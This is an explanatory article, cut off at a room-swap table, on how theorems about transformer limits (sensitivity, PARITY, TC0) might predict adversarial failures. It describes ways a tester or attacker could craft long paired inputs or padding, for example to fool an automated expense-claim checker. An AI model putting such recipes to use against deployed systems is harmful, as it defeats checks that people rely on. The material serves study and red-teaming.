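# Predicting Adversarial Failures from the Computational Limits of Transformers

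## What would it mean to predict an attack from a theorem?

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current large language models, the programs that answer questions, write code and act as agents. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Two years later, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs that a transformer of fixed size cannot compute certain very simple functions, and such limits are now the subject of a branch of theory. People who test AI systems for weaknesses mostly try inputs until something breaks. If they could use a proof to predict which inputs will break a model, they could start with those, and so could an attacker. Whether a proof makes this possible depends on what it establishes, which depends on a few facts about how the network computes.

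### How a transformer produces an answer

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens but is largely insensitive to their order, so designers include a position encoding that gives each token's position. The original transformer added sine and cosine values, computed from the position, to each token's vector. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position.

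The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer attention mixes information across positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. To carry out attention, position *i* compares a "query" vector of its own with a "key" vector at every position *j* it has access to (in a language model, itself and everything before it). Each comparison gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

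$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to one. Position *i* takes the weighted average of the vectors at all those positions and adds it to its own vector. This is called soft attention. Suppose one position scores 5 points higher than all the others, which tie. Among 100 positions, it receives about 60% of the weight. Among 10,000, the same lead gives it about 1.5%.

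Theorists often replace this with hard attention, an idealised version that reads only the highest-scoring position, or averages over the positions that tie for the highest score. Hard attention is easier to reason about, but deployed language models do not use it. Hahn defends the idealisation by citing studies in which trained models often concentrate their attention on one or a few positions. A theorem about hard attention applies to a real model only to the extent that the model's attention resembles hard attention.

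After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. This run from input to next token is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again. A model that writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer therefore gets many more passes. Most of the theorems in this field concern a single pass.

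A designer sets the number of layers before training, and each layer has its own trained weights, so the model cannot add layers for a longer input. A 40-layer model applies the same 40 layers to a ten-token question and to a 100,000-token contract. The longer input adds positions that are computed in parallel, but no sequential steps. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces a group of limits to this fixed sequential depth.

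The theory lets inputs grow without limit, although every real model has a maximum length. It does so because a maximum would make almost everything possible in principle, since a large enough network could store a table of all the answers. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, add that practical maximums keep rising, and that some of the problems appear even on short inputs. They cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn PARITY, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, on strings of only 2 to 50 bits.

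### What a limit theorem establishes

A limit theorem typically has this form: for every model of a certain kind and every sufficiently large input size, there is an input that the model answers wrongly or with little confidence. The input can depend on the model, so two models may fail on different inputs. For example, Hahn's proof for hard attention starts from a given transformer and fixes a few input symbols that capture its attention, so that it ignores nearly everything else. These symbols may be different for a transformer with other weights.

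A recent theorem shows how much such a statement can leave open. Take two very long sums that agree in everything except one digit somewhere in the middle. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that for a transformer with *L* layers and an input of *n* tokens, a change of this kind can shift the output scores by at most

$$C \cdot \frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

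where *C* is a number that depends only on the model. Now require the model to answer with some fixed confidence *c*, meaning that at every token its top choice leads the runner-up by more than *c*. The two sums have different totals, so somewhere the model's top choice has to change. Once the bound has fallen below *c*, the scores cannot move far enough for the model to give both totals with that lead. It must fail on at least one of the two sums.

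That is a real impossibility result, but a tester can do very little with it. It does not determine which of the two sums goes wrong. It also gives no usable length, because nobody has computed *C* for the model being tested, and the rest of the formula does not help. With 32 layers, $(\ln n)^{31}/n$ stays above one for any realistic prompt and drops below one only when *n* reaches about $10^{68}$. The result also does not identify the wrong answer, since the model might rank a different total first or rank the correct total first by a margin smaller than *c*.

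In that last case, there may be no visible failure. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a hand-built two-layer transformer that answers PARITY correctly at every length, but with confidence that approaches 50% as the input gets longer. Always choosing the most probable token would give the right answer every time, but sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as many chat products do, would give the wrong answer for nearly half of long inputs.

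Some theorems predict length better. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) counts how many internal states a model can distinguish, given that computers store numbers with limited precision. Prompts of *m* tokens can lead to only a limited number of different outputs, while the number of possible texts of *n* tokens grows exponentially with *n*. Once *n* exceeds a certain multiple of *m*, there are texts that no prompt of *m* tokens can produce. In the paper's experiments, the bound was within a factor of ten of what models achieved. The argument only compares two totals, so it does not identify which texts are unreachable.

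All these results concern expressivity, which is whether any setting of a model's weights computes a given function. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting. If no setting computes a function, no amount of training will produce a model of that design that does, but a proof that a setting exists does not show that training will find it. Chiang and Cholak, for example, could write down weights for PARITY but could not get a transformer to learn the task. Most of the theory deals with expressivity, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of that work as detached from the question of how training acquires an ability. In experiments, a failure of training can also be mistaken for a limit on expressivity. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that their transformers failed on PARITY, as several expressivity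 theories had predicted. But the networks did not even fit their training examples, which suggests that the failure came from training and not from the limits those theories describe.

### When an error becomes an attack

An adversarial failure is a wrong or harmful output on an input that somebody chose in order to get that output. A model that gets a very long sum wrong has usually just made an error, but the error becomes a security matter if someone chose the sum to cause it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers attacks and excludes plain inaccuracy. It defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) adopts a broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that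 an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the input is otherwise ordinary. The broader definition suits inputs derived from theorems, since a long sum is not a modified version of another input.

Red teaming is the search for such inputs before an attacker finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which dedicated people look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, often by searching for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour.

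An error is worth exploiting only if the attacker can choose the input and gains from the wrong answer. Suppose a company uses a model to reject expense claims with more than ten missing receipts, and the model miscounts on claims of over two hundred lines. An employee who learns this can pad a claim until it is long enough, but this helps only if the model tends to undercount missing receipts. Gilmer and colleagues make the same distinction between targeted attacks, which need one specific error, and untargeted attacks, for which any error will do. The theorem about long sums doesn't specify the direction of the error, so at most it suggests that untargeted attacks are possible.

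The danger also depends on how freely the attacker can choose the input. Gilmer and colleagues order the possibilities from changes that no human could notice to inputs without any constraint. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video or add a border, but viewers must still be able to watch the fight. Inputs derived from theory tend to be long and strange, such as thousands of bits or one symbol repeated many times, and would look odd in an ordinary document such as an expense claim. They are most dangerous where no person looks at the input and the software accepts anything.

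At best, theory can give an attacker an input family, which is a set of inputs defined by a rule, usually with an adjustable size, such as "all sums of *n* single digits". The attacker can use such a rule without access to the model's weights or long trial and error. But the rule is public, so the defender can use it too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's particular model amounts to a fixed source of inputs, which the defender can sample to train a better model. If the weakness is one of learnability, meaning that a solution exists but training failed to find it, a better training method may remove it. If the weakness is one of expressivity, meaning that no solution exists, training can at most push the failure to larger sizes, and an attacker who is free to choose the size can use those larger inputs.

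### What a useful prediction has to name

For a prediction to be useful to testers and possible to refute with a test, it must specify in advance the task, the input family, the size at which failure begins, and some easy control inputs on which the model should succeed.

The task is a question with a definite right answer at every input size. Altabaa and colleagues treat a task as a series of problems, one for each input size, all covered by a single finite description. They then test whether one network design keeps solving the problems as they grow.

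A prediction has to specify the family of inputs where the worst case lies, as well as the task, because a model can do well on most inputs and badly on a few. For example, it is easy to judge whether a string holds more ones than zeros when nine bits in ten are ones, and much harder when the lead is a single bit. Yuan and colleagues make the general point that the average error over typical inputs can be tiny while the worst-case error, which is what attackers care about, stays large.

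Theorems are least useful for predicting the input size at which a model will fail. No experiment can refute a prediction of failure "for sufficiently large inputs", because a model that succeeds at 500 items might still fail at 5,000. In practice, experimenters choose the sizes themselves. Altabaa and colleagues tested pretrained language models on inputs of up to 128 items and graded each model at that largest size, which they chose without deriving it from any of the seven theories they compared. They also had to choose a threshold for success. They counted a task as solved when a model scored at least 90% on $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. On a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, that means 95% accuracy.

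Controls are needed because models fail on long inputs for many reasons. A model that fails PARITY on a thousand bits may have split the string into awkward tokens or misread the instructions, neither of which has to do with the theorem. A control gives the model the same strings with an easier question, such as whether they contain any ones. If the model fails the control too, its failure on the hard task is no evidence for the theory. Altabaa and colleagues included two such tasks, "all" and "any", which are easy according to all seven theories and which both their small transformers and the best of the pretrained models solved.

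A complete prediction might be that, without intermediate text, a particular model will score below 90% on totals of *n* single digits whenever *n* is 60 or more, but will still name the largest digit in the same kind of list at *n* = 500. (The numbers are invented.) The prediction has to be recorded before the test, because the theories disagree so often that it is easy to find one that fits the result afterwards. For example, three of the seven theories predict that transformers will fail to determine whether ones outnumber zeros, and four predict that they will succeed, so either result would fit some theory.

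## Why does attention struggle when one symbol decides the answer?

An electronic door has a button that locks it when it is unlocked and unlocks it when it is locked. Each of the 1,000 lines in the door's log records either a button press or someone walking past. If the door started unlocked, it is locked now if the number of presses is odd. This is PARITY, with presses as ones and passers-by as zeros. Changing any one line from a press to a walk-past, or the reverse, changes the answer. PARITY also occurs in language. Hahn points out that evaluating a statement under a stack of negations depends on whether the number of negations is even or odd.

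An ordinary program solves the door problem with one bit of memory, which it flips at every press. A recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, can do the same. A transformer has no such state within a single forward pass. It gathers information from many positions by averaging, and one symbol has little effect on an average over a thousand positions.

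### How sensitive a task is

The sensitivity of a function *f* on a string *x*, written $s(x,f)$, is the number of positions where changing the symbol would change the right answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ bit strings of length *n*:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} s(x,f)$$

In a three-bit string, flipping any bit changes the answer to PARITY, so the average number of bits that can change the answer is 3. MAJORITY is the task of saying whether ones outnumber zeros. No single flip changes the majority in 000 or 111, and exactly two flips do in each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8, or 1.5. For FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit, the average is 1.

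These tasks move apart as the strings get longer:

| Task | Average sensitivity | At 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | *n* | 101 |
| MAJORITY | order $\sqrt{n}$ | about 8 |
| Any function of *k* fixed positions | at most *k* | at most *k* |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 |

The average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows slowly with input length because near ties are rare among random strings. In a near tie, flipping any one of about half the bits changes the answer. A string of 101 bits with 51 ones has 51 such bits, while a string with 60 ones has none. MAJORITY is therefore insensitive on most inputs but very sensitive on a small set of them, which the average does not show.

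Altabaa and colleagues predict that a task will be hard for transformers if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to *n*. By that rule, PARITY is hard and the other tasks in the table are not. They add that the theory covers only yes-or-no functions of bits drawn uniformly at random, which leaves out most real documents.

### The proof for hard attention

Hahn's proof for hard attention fixes a few input symbols that capture the model's attention and leaves the rest free. Fixing some inputs this way is called a restriction, a tool from the study of logic circuits.

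Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In the first layer, a head's query at position *i* depends only on the symbol there, so with bits there are just two possible queries. For each query, we can rank all the positions by the highest score each could reach with any symbol. If we fix the top-ranked position to the symbol that gives it its highest score, no lower-ranked position can outscore it, so for that query the head will never attend to any of them, whatever they contain.

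There are *n* positions with several heads each, so fixing a separate bit for every head would use up the whole input. Hahn instead starts by fixing bits that capture many heads at once. The proof then fixes a random selection of the remaining bits. This selection has a nonzero probability of capturing all the remaining heads, so a selection that works must exist. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a limited number of free bits, so the first layer can be absorbed into the input. Repeating the procedure removes the second layer, then the third, until no attention is left.

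Under the resulting theorem, we can choose any share *C* below 1 and, for long enough inputs, leave at least *Cn* bits free while the output depends on at most *c* of them, where *c* does not grow with *n*. With two layers and *C* = 0.9, the procedure fixes about 5% of the bits per layer. Once more than *c* bits are free, at least one of them has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

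The argument fails for some tasks where a single symbol can decide the answer, such as checking whether a string is all ones. Hard attention can do this easily because a head can look for a zero and reject the string if it finds one. Fixing one bit to zero determines the answer, so the transformer can ignore the other bits, whereas in PARITY the answer stays undetermined until every bit is fixed.

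The theorem is a weak guide to testing. At each layer, Hahn's bound on the number of relevant inputs grows from *c* to $c(2^c kH + 1)$, where *H* is the number of heads and *k* is a constant that must be large for the proof to work. Even with one head and an unrealistically small *k* of 10, the bound is 21 inputs after one layer and about 440 million after two. The proof does not guarantee any errors on sequences shorter than the bound.

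### Why soft attention dilutes a single symbol

Soft attention gives every position some weight, so the previous argument fails, and Hahn uses a different one. The weights and the vectors in a given model have limited size, so attention scores lie between some −*A* and *A*. No position can then receive a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

which shrinks as the input grows. Now change one symbol, at position *i*, and follow the effect upwards. In the first layer the vector at position *i* itself may change a lot, because each position keeps a copy of its own vector. Every other position sees the change only through its average, where position *i* has a weight of order 1/*n*. In the next layer, a given position receives a large change from position *i* with a tiny weight, and tiny changes from everywhere else with weights that add up to at most one. The total is again of order 1/*n*. The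 feed-forward networks can multiply the change by a constant, and the number of layers is fixed, so at the final position, where the model reads off its answer, the change is still of order 1/*n*.

The simplest case is uniform attention, in which every position has weight 1/*n*. Suppose half the bits are ones and we change one zero to a one. The table shows how the average changes, and how confident a model could be if later layers multiplied that change by 10 and placed the two strings equally far on either side of the decision boundary. The last column gives the factor needed to answer both strings with 90% confidence.

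| Bits | Average before and after | Best confidence with a factor of 10 | Factor needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 62% | 44 |
| 100 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 51.2% | 439 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 → 0.501 | 50.1% | 4,394 |

A model can therefore handle longer inputs by having larger weights, but any given set of weights runs out at some length.

Hahn's model is an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. Language models are decoders, which attend only backwards. An early symbol has more influence in a decoder because early positions average over fewer symbols. With uniform attention, changing the first symbol moves the average at position *j* by 1/*j*. If the final position then averages those changes in the next layer, its value moves by about (ln *n*)/*n*. Each layer after the first contributes one factor of ln *n*, which gives the bound of Qiao and colleagues on long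 sums.

Hahn uses this lemma to derive a limit on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer. On a balanced yes-or-no question, guessing scores 1 bit and certainty in the right answer scores 0. For PARITY, the model's score approaches 1 bit as the input grows. The lemma does not limit accuracy, and Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

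The lemma also applies to tasks that transformers handle well, such as FIRST. One symbol decides the answer in FIRST, so the lemma predicts that confidence will fall as the input gets longer. The shrinking influence of each symbol therefore cannot alone explain why PARITY is so much harder.

### A transformer that computes PARITY anyway

The two-layer transformer that Chiang and Cholak built for PARITY counts the ones, finds the position whose number equals the count, and checks whether that position is odd or even. On the string 10110, the count is 3, position 3 is odd, so the answer is "odd".

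The first layer attends uniformly to get *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones and *n* counts the bits plus one extra token at position 0, where the model produces its answer. Each position has its own number *i* available as *i*/*n*. The feed-forward network compares the two and leaves a mark of size 1/*n* at the position where *i* = *k*. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. For even *n* the final score is

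$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where *c* sets how strongly the heads prefer their own kind of position. The score is positive when *k* is odd and negative when it is even, so the sign is always right.

The network's confidence in the right answer falls toward 50% as the string gets longer, because the mark starts at 1/*n* and the second round of averaging divides it by *n* again. Since tanh *c* is always below 1, that confidence is at most 50.5% for *n* = 10, 50.005% for *n* = 100 and 50.00005% for *n* = 1,000. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its accuracy was perfect, but its cross-entropy was close to 1 bit on the longer strings.

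#### Restoring confidence with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, a standard component, rescales each vector to a common size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{var} + \varepsilon}$, where var is their variance and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that erases everything except *s* and −*s*. If ε is zero, normalisation then rescales this pair to a fixed size however small *s* was, so the model can be made arbitrarily confident on inputs of any length.

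Real implementations use a positive ε. Chiang and Cholak used 0.00001 in their training experiments, so one normalisation can enlarge a signal by a factor of at most about 316. This helps only up to some length. In their tests with a positive ε, the hand-built network's cross-entropy was lower than without normalisation but still climbed towards 1 bit.

#### Scaling attention by log *n*

Their other remedy multiplies all attention scores by log *n*, where *n* is the input length. Suppose one position scores 1 point higher than the rest. After scaling, the gap is log *n*, which gives that position *n* times the weight of any other. There are *n* − 1 others, so it keeps about half of the total weight at any length. This solves FIRST, where the model needs to find one position, but not PARITY, where every position matters and favoring one does not help.

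Dilution also hurts trained models on FIRST. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on short strings and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits. Without the scaling, accuracy fell short of perfect, and models trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing. With it, models reached perfect accuracy at every training length they tried. The scaling also helped English-to-Vietnamese models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It raised their BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4.

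To explain the failures, they analyse a one-layer model in which the first position has a lead of *c* points but the other positions still contribute a little. The model is right on every string of length *n* only while *c* exceeds log(*n* − 1). With *c* = 5, it is right on every string of up to 148 bits. On strings of 999 bits that begin with 0, it is wrong whenever there are at least 574 ones, because together they outweigh the zeros, even with the first bit's lead. This prediction is much more useful than "some long input fails" because it gives a length, a pattern of padding and the direction of the error. But it applies to a toy model with a known *c*, and a tester would have to estimate the corresponding number in a real model.

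### Solutions that training does not reach

Chiang and Cholak tried many training settings for PARITY without success, and their own construction suggests why. When they varied the single weight that computes *k*/*n*, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) swung rapidly up and down on either side of the correct value. This happens because a weight that is 0.1% too large turns a count of 500 into 500.5, halfway between an odd position and an even one. Training follows the slope of the loss downhill, and here the slope gives almost no indication of where the solution lies.

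Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this fragility extends beyond one construction. To compute a very sensitive function on long inputs, a transformer with weights of limited size has to enlarge tiny differences enormously. Layer normalisation does this only when the entries of a vector are almost equal, so that the variance it divides by is close to zero. For PARITY, the square of the enlargement must grow at least about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A small random change to the weights pushes the entries apart, which reduces the enlargement, and the model loses its sensitivity.

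They measure this fragility as sharpness, which is the average squared change in the output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. The outputs are +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. For a model with such outputs whose vectors are much longer than its stack of layers is deep, sharpness on very long inputs is at least about

$$\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}$$

even when the change in the weights is arbitrarily small. For PARITY this ratio is 1, which is the squared error of a model that outputs 0, midway between the two answers, on every string. For MAJORITY it is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and for FIRST it is 1/*n*, so for both the bound vanishes. This separates PARITY from FIRST, which the dilution lemma could not do.

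The result also explains why, in experiments, models that learn PARITY at one length often fail on longer strings. Even if training gets very close to weights that work at every length, any remaining error in the weights ruins the answers once the input is long enough.

#### What the experiments found

Hahn and Rofin trained transformer encoders on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN (the average of the bits) at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each combination. For the runs that converged, they measured sharpness, which is how far the outputs move when small random noise is added to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For the other three tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose.

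In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as sharpness shot up. This is consistent with a narrow minimum in the loss that training has to find. The transformers did learn PARITY at these short, fixed lengths, so "hard to learn" means that learning gets harder as length grows. The experiments do not identify a length at which learning stops.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin tested whether transformers favour low-sensitivity functions when more than one function fits the training data. They created random functions of 10 bits and trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the models' functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the effect was strongest with the fewest training examples. This suggests that where training examples are sparse, a model will tend to give the same answer to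 neighbouring inputs that deserve different ones.

In a final experiment, a model wrote down the running parity after each bit, so each step depended only on the previous result and one new bit. Sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. The difficulty therefore comes from computing the answer in one go.

The theorem concerns encoders, very long inputs and the shape of the loss. It does not describe how training proceeds or give the input length at which a particular model will fail.

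### What the 2026 proofs add

Hahn's lemma limits confidence but not accuracy, so it left open whether one layer of soft attention could compute PARITY correctly. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one layer cannot. Their first version, in February, covered a single head, and a later version covers any fixed number of heads.

The proof relies on the fact that each head in a one-layer transformer produces a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums with one term per bit. After the feed-forward network, the decision depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, all of limited degree. A known theorem implies that only about $\sqrt{n}$ (times a power of log *n*) single-bit changes to a random string alter any of these signs. A one-layer transformer therefore has roughly the average sensitivity of MAJORITY,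 far below the *n* that PARITY requires.

A short count shows how badly such a model must do. Take all pairs of strings that differ in one bit. The right answer differs within every pair, but if the model's average sensitivity is *a*, its answer differs in only a fraction *a*/*n* of them. In each remaining pair it is wrong exactly once. Its error rate over all strings is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a}{n}\right)$$

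At 101 bits, a model with average sensitivity as low as MAJORITY's would get at least 46% of strings wrong, rather than just being less confident about them.

Making the single layer's vectors longer does not help. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) considers one attention layer followed by a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials). It shows that to compute parity, the number of heads times the degree of that function must grow in proportion to the input length.

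More layers help. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY with soft attention and no layer normalisation, and the construction works for both encoders and decoders. Earlier constructions each relied on an unusual feature, such as hard attention, layer normalisation with ε set to zero, or a position encoding that depends on the total length. Like Chiang and Cholak's design, the four-layer transformer finds the position whose number equals the count of ones. Its output stays close to +1 or −1 on long inputs, so the model's confidence does not fall as the input grows.

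That is consistent with Hahn's lemma, which assumes that scores have a fixed limit. The new construction uses a position encoding with terms such as $i^{10}$, which reaches $10^{30}$ at position 1,000, so the scores grow with input length and attention can always concentrate on the right position. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. It shows that suitable weights exist for a four-layer transformer, but not that training would find them.

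#### Functions that almost every transformer misses

The strongest claim about learning comes from Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (June 2026). *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* considers how many strings have each level of sensitivity, as well as the average. It focuses on strings with sensitivity zero, where no single change alters the answer. PARITY has no such strings, and neither does FIRST, since changing the first bit always changes its answer. MAJORITY has very many, because most strings are not near a tie.

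They require a transformer to answer every string with at least some fixed margin, and they consider layer normalisation with ε = 0, the setting most favourable to the transformer. If the weights are chosen at random, then with probability 1 the model has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length *N*, where *D* is the length of its vectors and *L* the number of layers. A function with fewer such strings is out of reach for almost every setting of the weights. The settings that compute it at all lengths occupy zero volume among all possible settings, just as a line occupies zero area in a plane.

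The paper calls these functions unlearnable, but its theorem is about random weights. Training does not draw weights at random, and it can approach points even in a set of zero volume. To connect the theorem to training, Kövér and colleagues cite work that links how well a trained network generalises to the volume of weights that fit the target. That makes failure likely without proving that training must fail.

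The theorem puts FIRST in the same class as PARITY, yet every model trained on FIRST learned it perfectly at 100 bits, as did every model trained on MAJORITY. The models trained on PARITY at the same length did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities. At lengths that people can test, average sensitivity sorted these three tasks correctly and the newer criterion did not.

The mismatch arises because the guarantee holds only for "sufficiently large" *N*. Hahn and Rofin mention LLaMA 7B, a language model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For an encoder of that shape, the formula requires about $N^{59}$ strings of sensitivity zero, which is more than the total number of bit strings until *N* reaches about 535. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for smaller *N*, and it may not hold until *N* is much larger.

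When ε is positive, as in real models, Kövér and colleagues prove that no transformer of this kind can compute a function on arbitrarily long inputs at a fixed margin, unless the function always gives the same answer. The cause is again the dilution Hahn described. Because the result predicts failure on every question once inputs are long enough, it doesn't help a tester choose which questions to try first.

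#### When only a few positions count

There is some disagreement about parity over a few fixed positions, such as whether bits 3, 17 and 40 contain an odd number of ones. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* that a transformer with *k* trainable heads can learn parity over *k* positions. The number of weights it needs depends on *k* and not on input length, because attention can pick out the relevant positions.

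Kövér and colleagues list the same task among those that almost every transformer fails at. The two theorems are compatible because Han and Ghoshdastidar train a separate model for each length, while Kövér and colleagues require one set of weights to work at all lengths. But Kövér and colleagues' experiments are less favourable than the positive theorem. Training on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, with between 5 and 50 positions counting, gave results similar to those for full PARITY. Han and Ghoshdastidar assume training on every possible string, which at 100 bits would mean about $10^{30}$ examples. Having few decisive positions makes a task easier to represent, but finding them may still be hard.

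### The inputs this points to

The natural test is a pair of long inputs that differ in one symbol and have opposite right answers. For example, the tester can change one press to a passer-by in a door log of *n* lines and ask the same question about both versions. Stacked negations would also work. The tester can lengthen the input without changing the question. As a control, the tester can ask an easier question about the same log, such as whether the first line is a press.

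For MAJORITY, Hahn and Rofin's bound implies that the difficulty lies in nearly balanced strings, so the pair should fall on either side of a tie, with 51 ones in one 101-bit string and 50 in the other. For a question about a single position, the analysis of FIRST suggests filling the rest of the input with the opposite symbol.

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can look for dilution before the model gives any wrong answers. The dilution lemma implies that, once the input is long enough, the gap between the model's scores on the two members of a pair should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so doubling the length should halve it. If the gap stays the same as the input grows, the model avoids dilution at those lengths in some way, such as through larger scores or intermediate text.

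An attacker needs only two inputs that have different correct answers but get the same answer from the model. One of the model's answers must be wrong, and a few lines of ordinary code will show which. The attacker can then submit only the input the model gets wrong, although the error may not help the attacker, as with the padded expense claims.

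## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

To answer the door question, a model only needs the number of button presses, but in many other records the order of events matters too. If Anna and Ben swap rooms and then Ben and Carla do, Anna ends up in a different room than if the swaps had happened in reverse order. A transformer can't work through a long log one swap per layer, because the log has more swaps than the model has layers. It needs a shortcut that handles many swaps at once. Circuit complexity is the branch of theory that studies which problems have such shortcuts.

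### Transformers as shallow circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit takes if all the gates at each level work at the same time. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*.

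The class AC0 contains the problems that such families can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and the AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a fixed value.

Each transformer layer performs a fixed kind of parallel computation, so a circuit that imitates a fixed number of layers can have constant depth. The gates it needs depend on the type of attention. Hard attention that reads a single position only has to find the highest score, and AND, OR and NOT gates can do this by comparing every pair of positions. Altabaa and colleagues report that Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that AC0 circuits can simulate any transformer of this kind. Since AC0 circuits can compute neither PARITY nor MAJORITY, these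 transformers cannot compute them either.

Soft attention takes averages, which requires adding up *n* numbers. AC0 circuits can add two numbers but not *n* of them. If they could, they could solve MAJORITY by adding up *n* bits and comparing the total with *n*/2. Threshold gates make the sum easy. All the bits feed into *n* gates that test whether the total is at least 1, at least 2 and so on, and the highest threshold reached is the total. With four bits, the total is odd exactly when it reaches 1 but not 2, or 3 but not 4. PARITY is therefore in TC0.

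The lecture notes *Transformers with softmax attention* show that the other operations in a transformer also fit into constant depth with threshold gates, provided that numbers have on the order of log *n* bits. A sum like 1 − 1 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs care, because rounding to the scale of the largest term would give zero. The proof, by Merrill and Sabharwal, instead rescales every term to the smallest one. The resulting integers are very long, but TC0 circuits can still add them.

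The assumption of log *n* bits lets precision grow with the input. With a fixed number of bits, a model cannot attend evenly to a very long input, because each weight of 1/*n* eventually rounds to zero. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, this happens at about 33 million tokens. Altabaa and colleagues note that fixed precision limits even soft-attention transformers to AC0. Real hardware uses a fixed 16 or 32 bits, but log₂ *n* is only 20 for a million tokens, so the assumption is not far from real hardware at the lengths people use.

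A single forward pass cannot solve problems outside TC0, and many problems inside it may also be out of reach. In *NoPE*, Köcher, Kozachinskiy and colleagues found a counting task in TC0 that no transformer with average-hard attention can do, whatever its position encoding. Average-hard attention averages over the positions tied for the highest score, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) defines it as the limit of softmax attention as the gaps between scores grow without bound. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) calls TC0 an overly optimistic bound on practical ability, because transformers fail to learn many of the functions in it, including PARITY.

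The TC0 limit also cannot explain every failure that people attribute to it. Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the tasks that constant depth rules out, but adding two numbers is possible even in AC0. To predict a failure from the TC0 limit, a tester needs a task outside TC0.

### Five people in five rooms

Here is a log of six room swaps.

| Step | Rooms swapped | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
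|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Ben | Anna | Carla | Dan | Eva |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | Ben | Eva | Carla | Dan | Anna |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | Ben | Eva | Dan | Carla | Anna |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | Anna | Eva | Dan | Carla | Ben |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | Anna | Dan | Eva | Carla | Ben |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | Carla | Dan | Eva | Anna | Ben |

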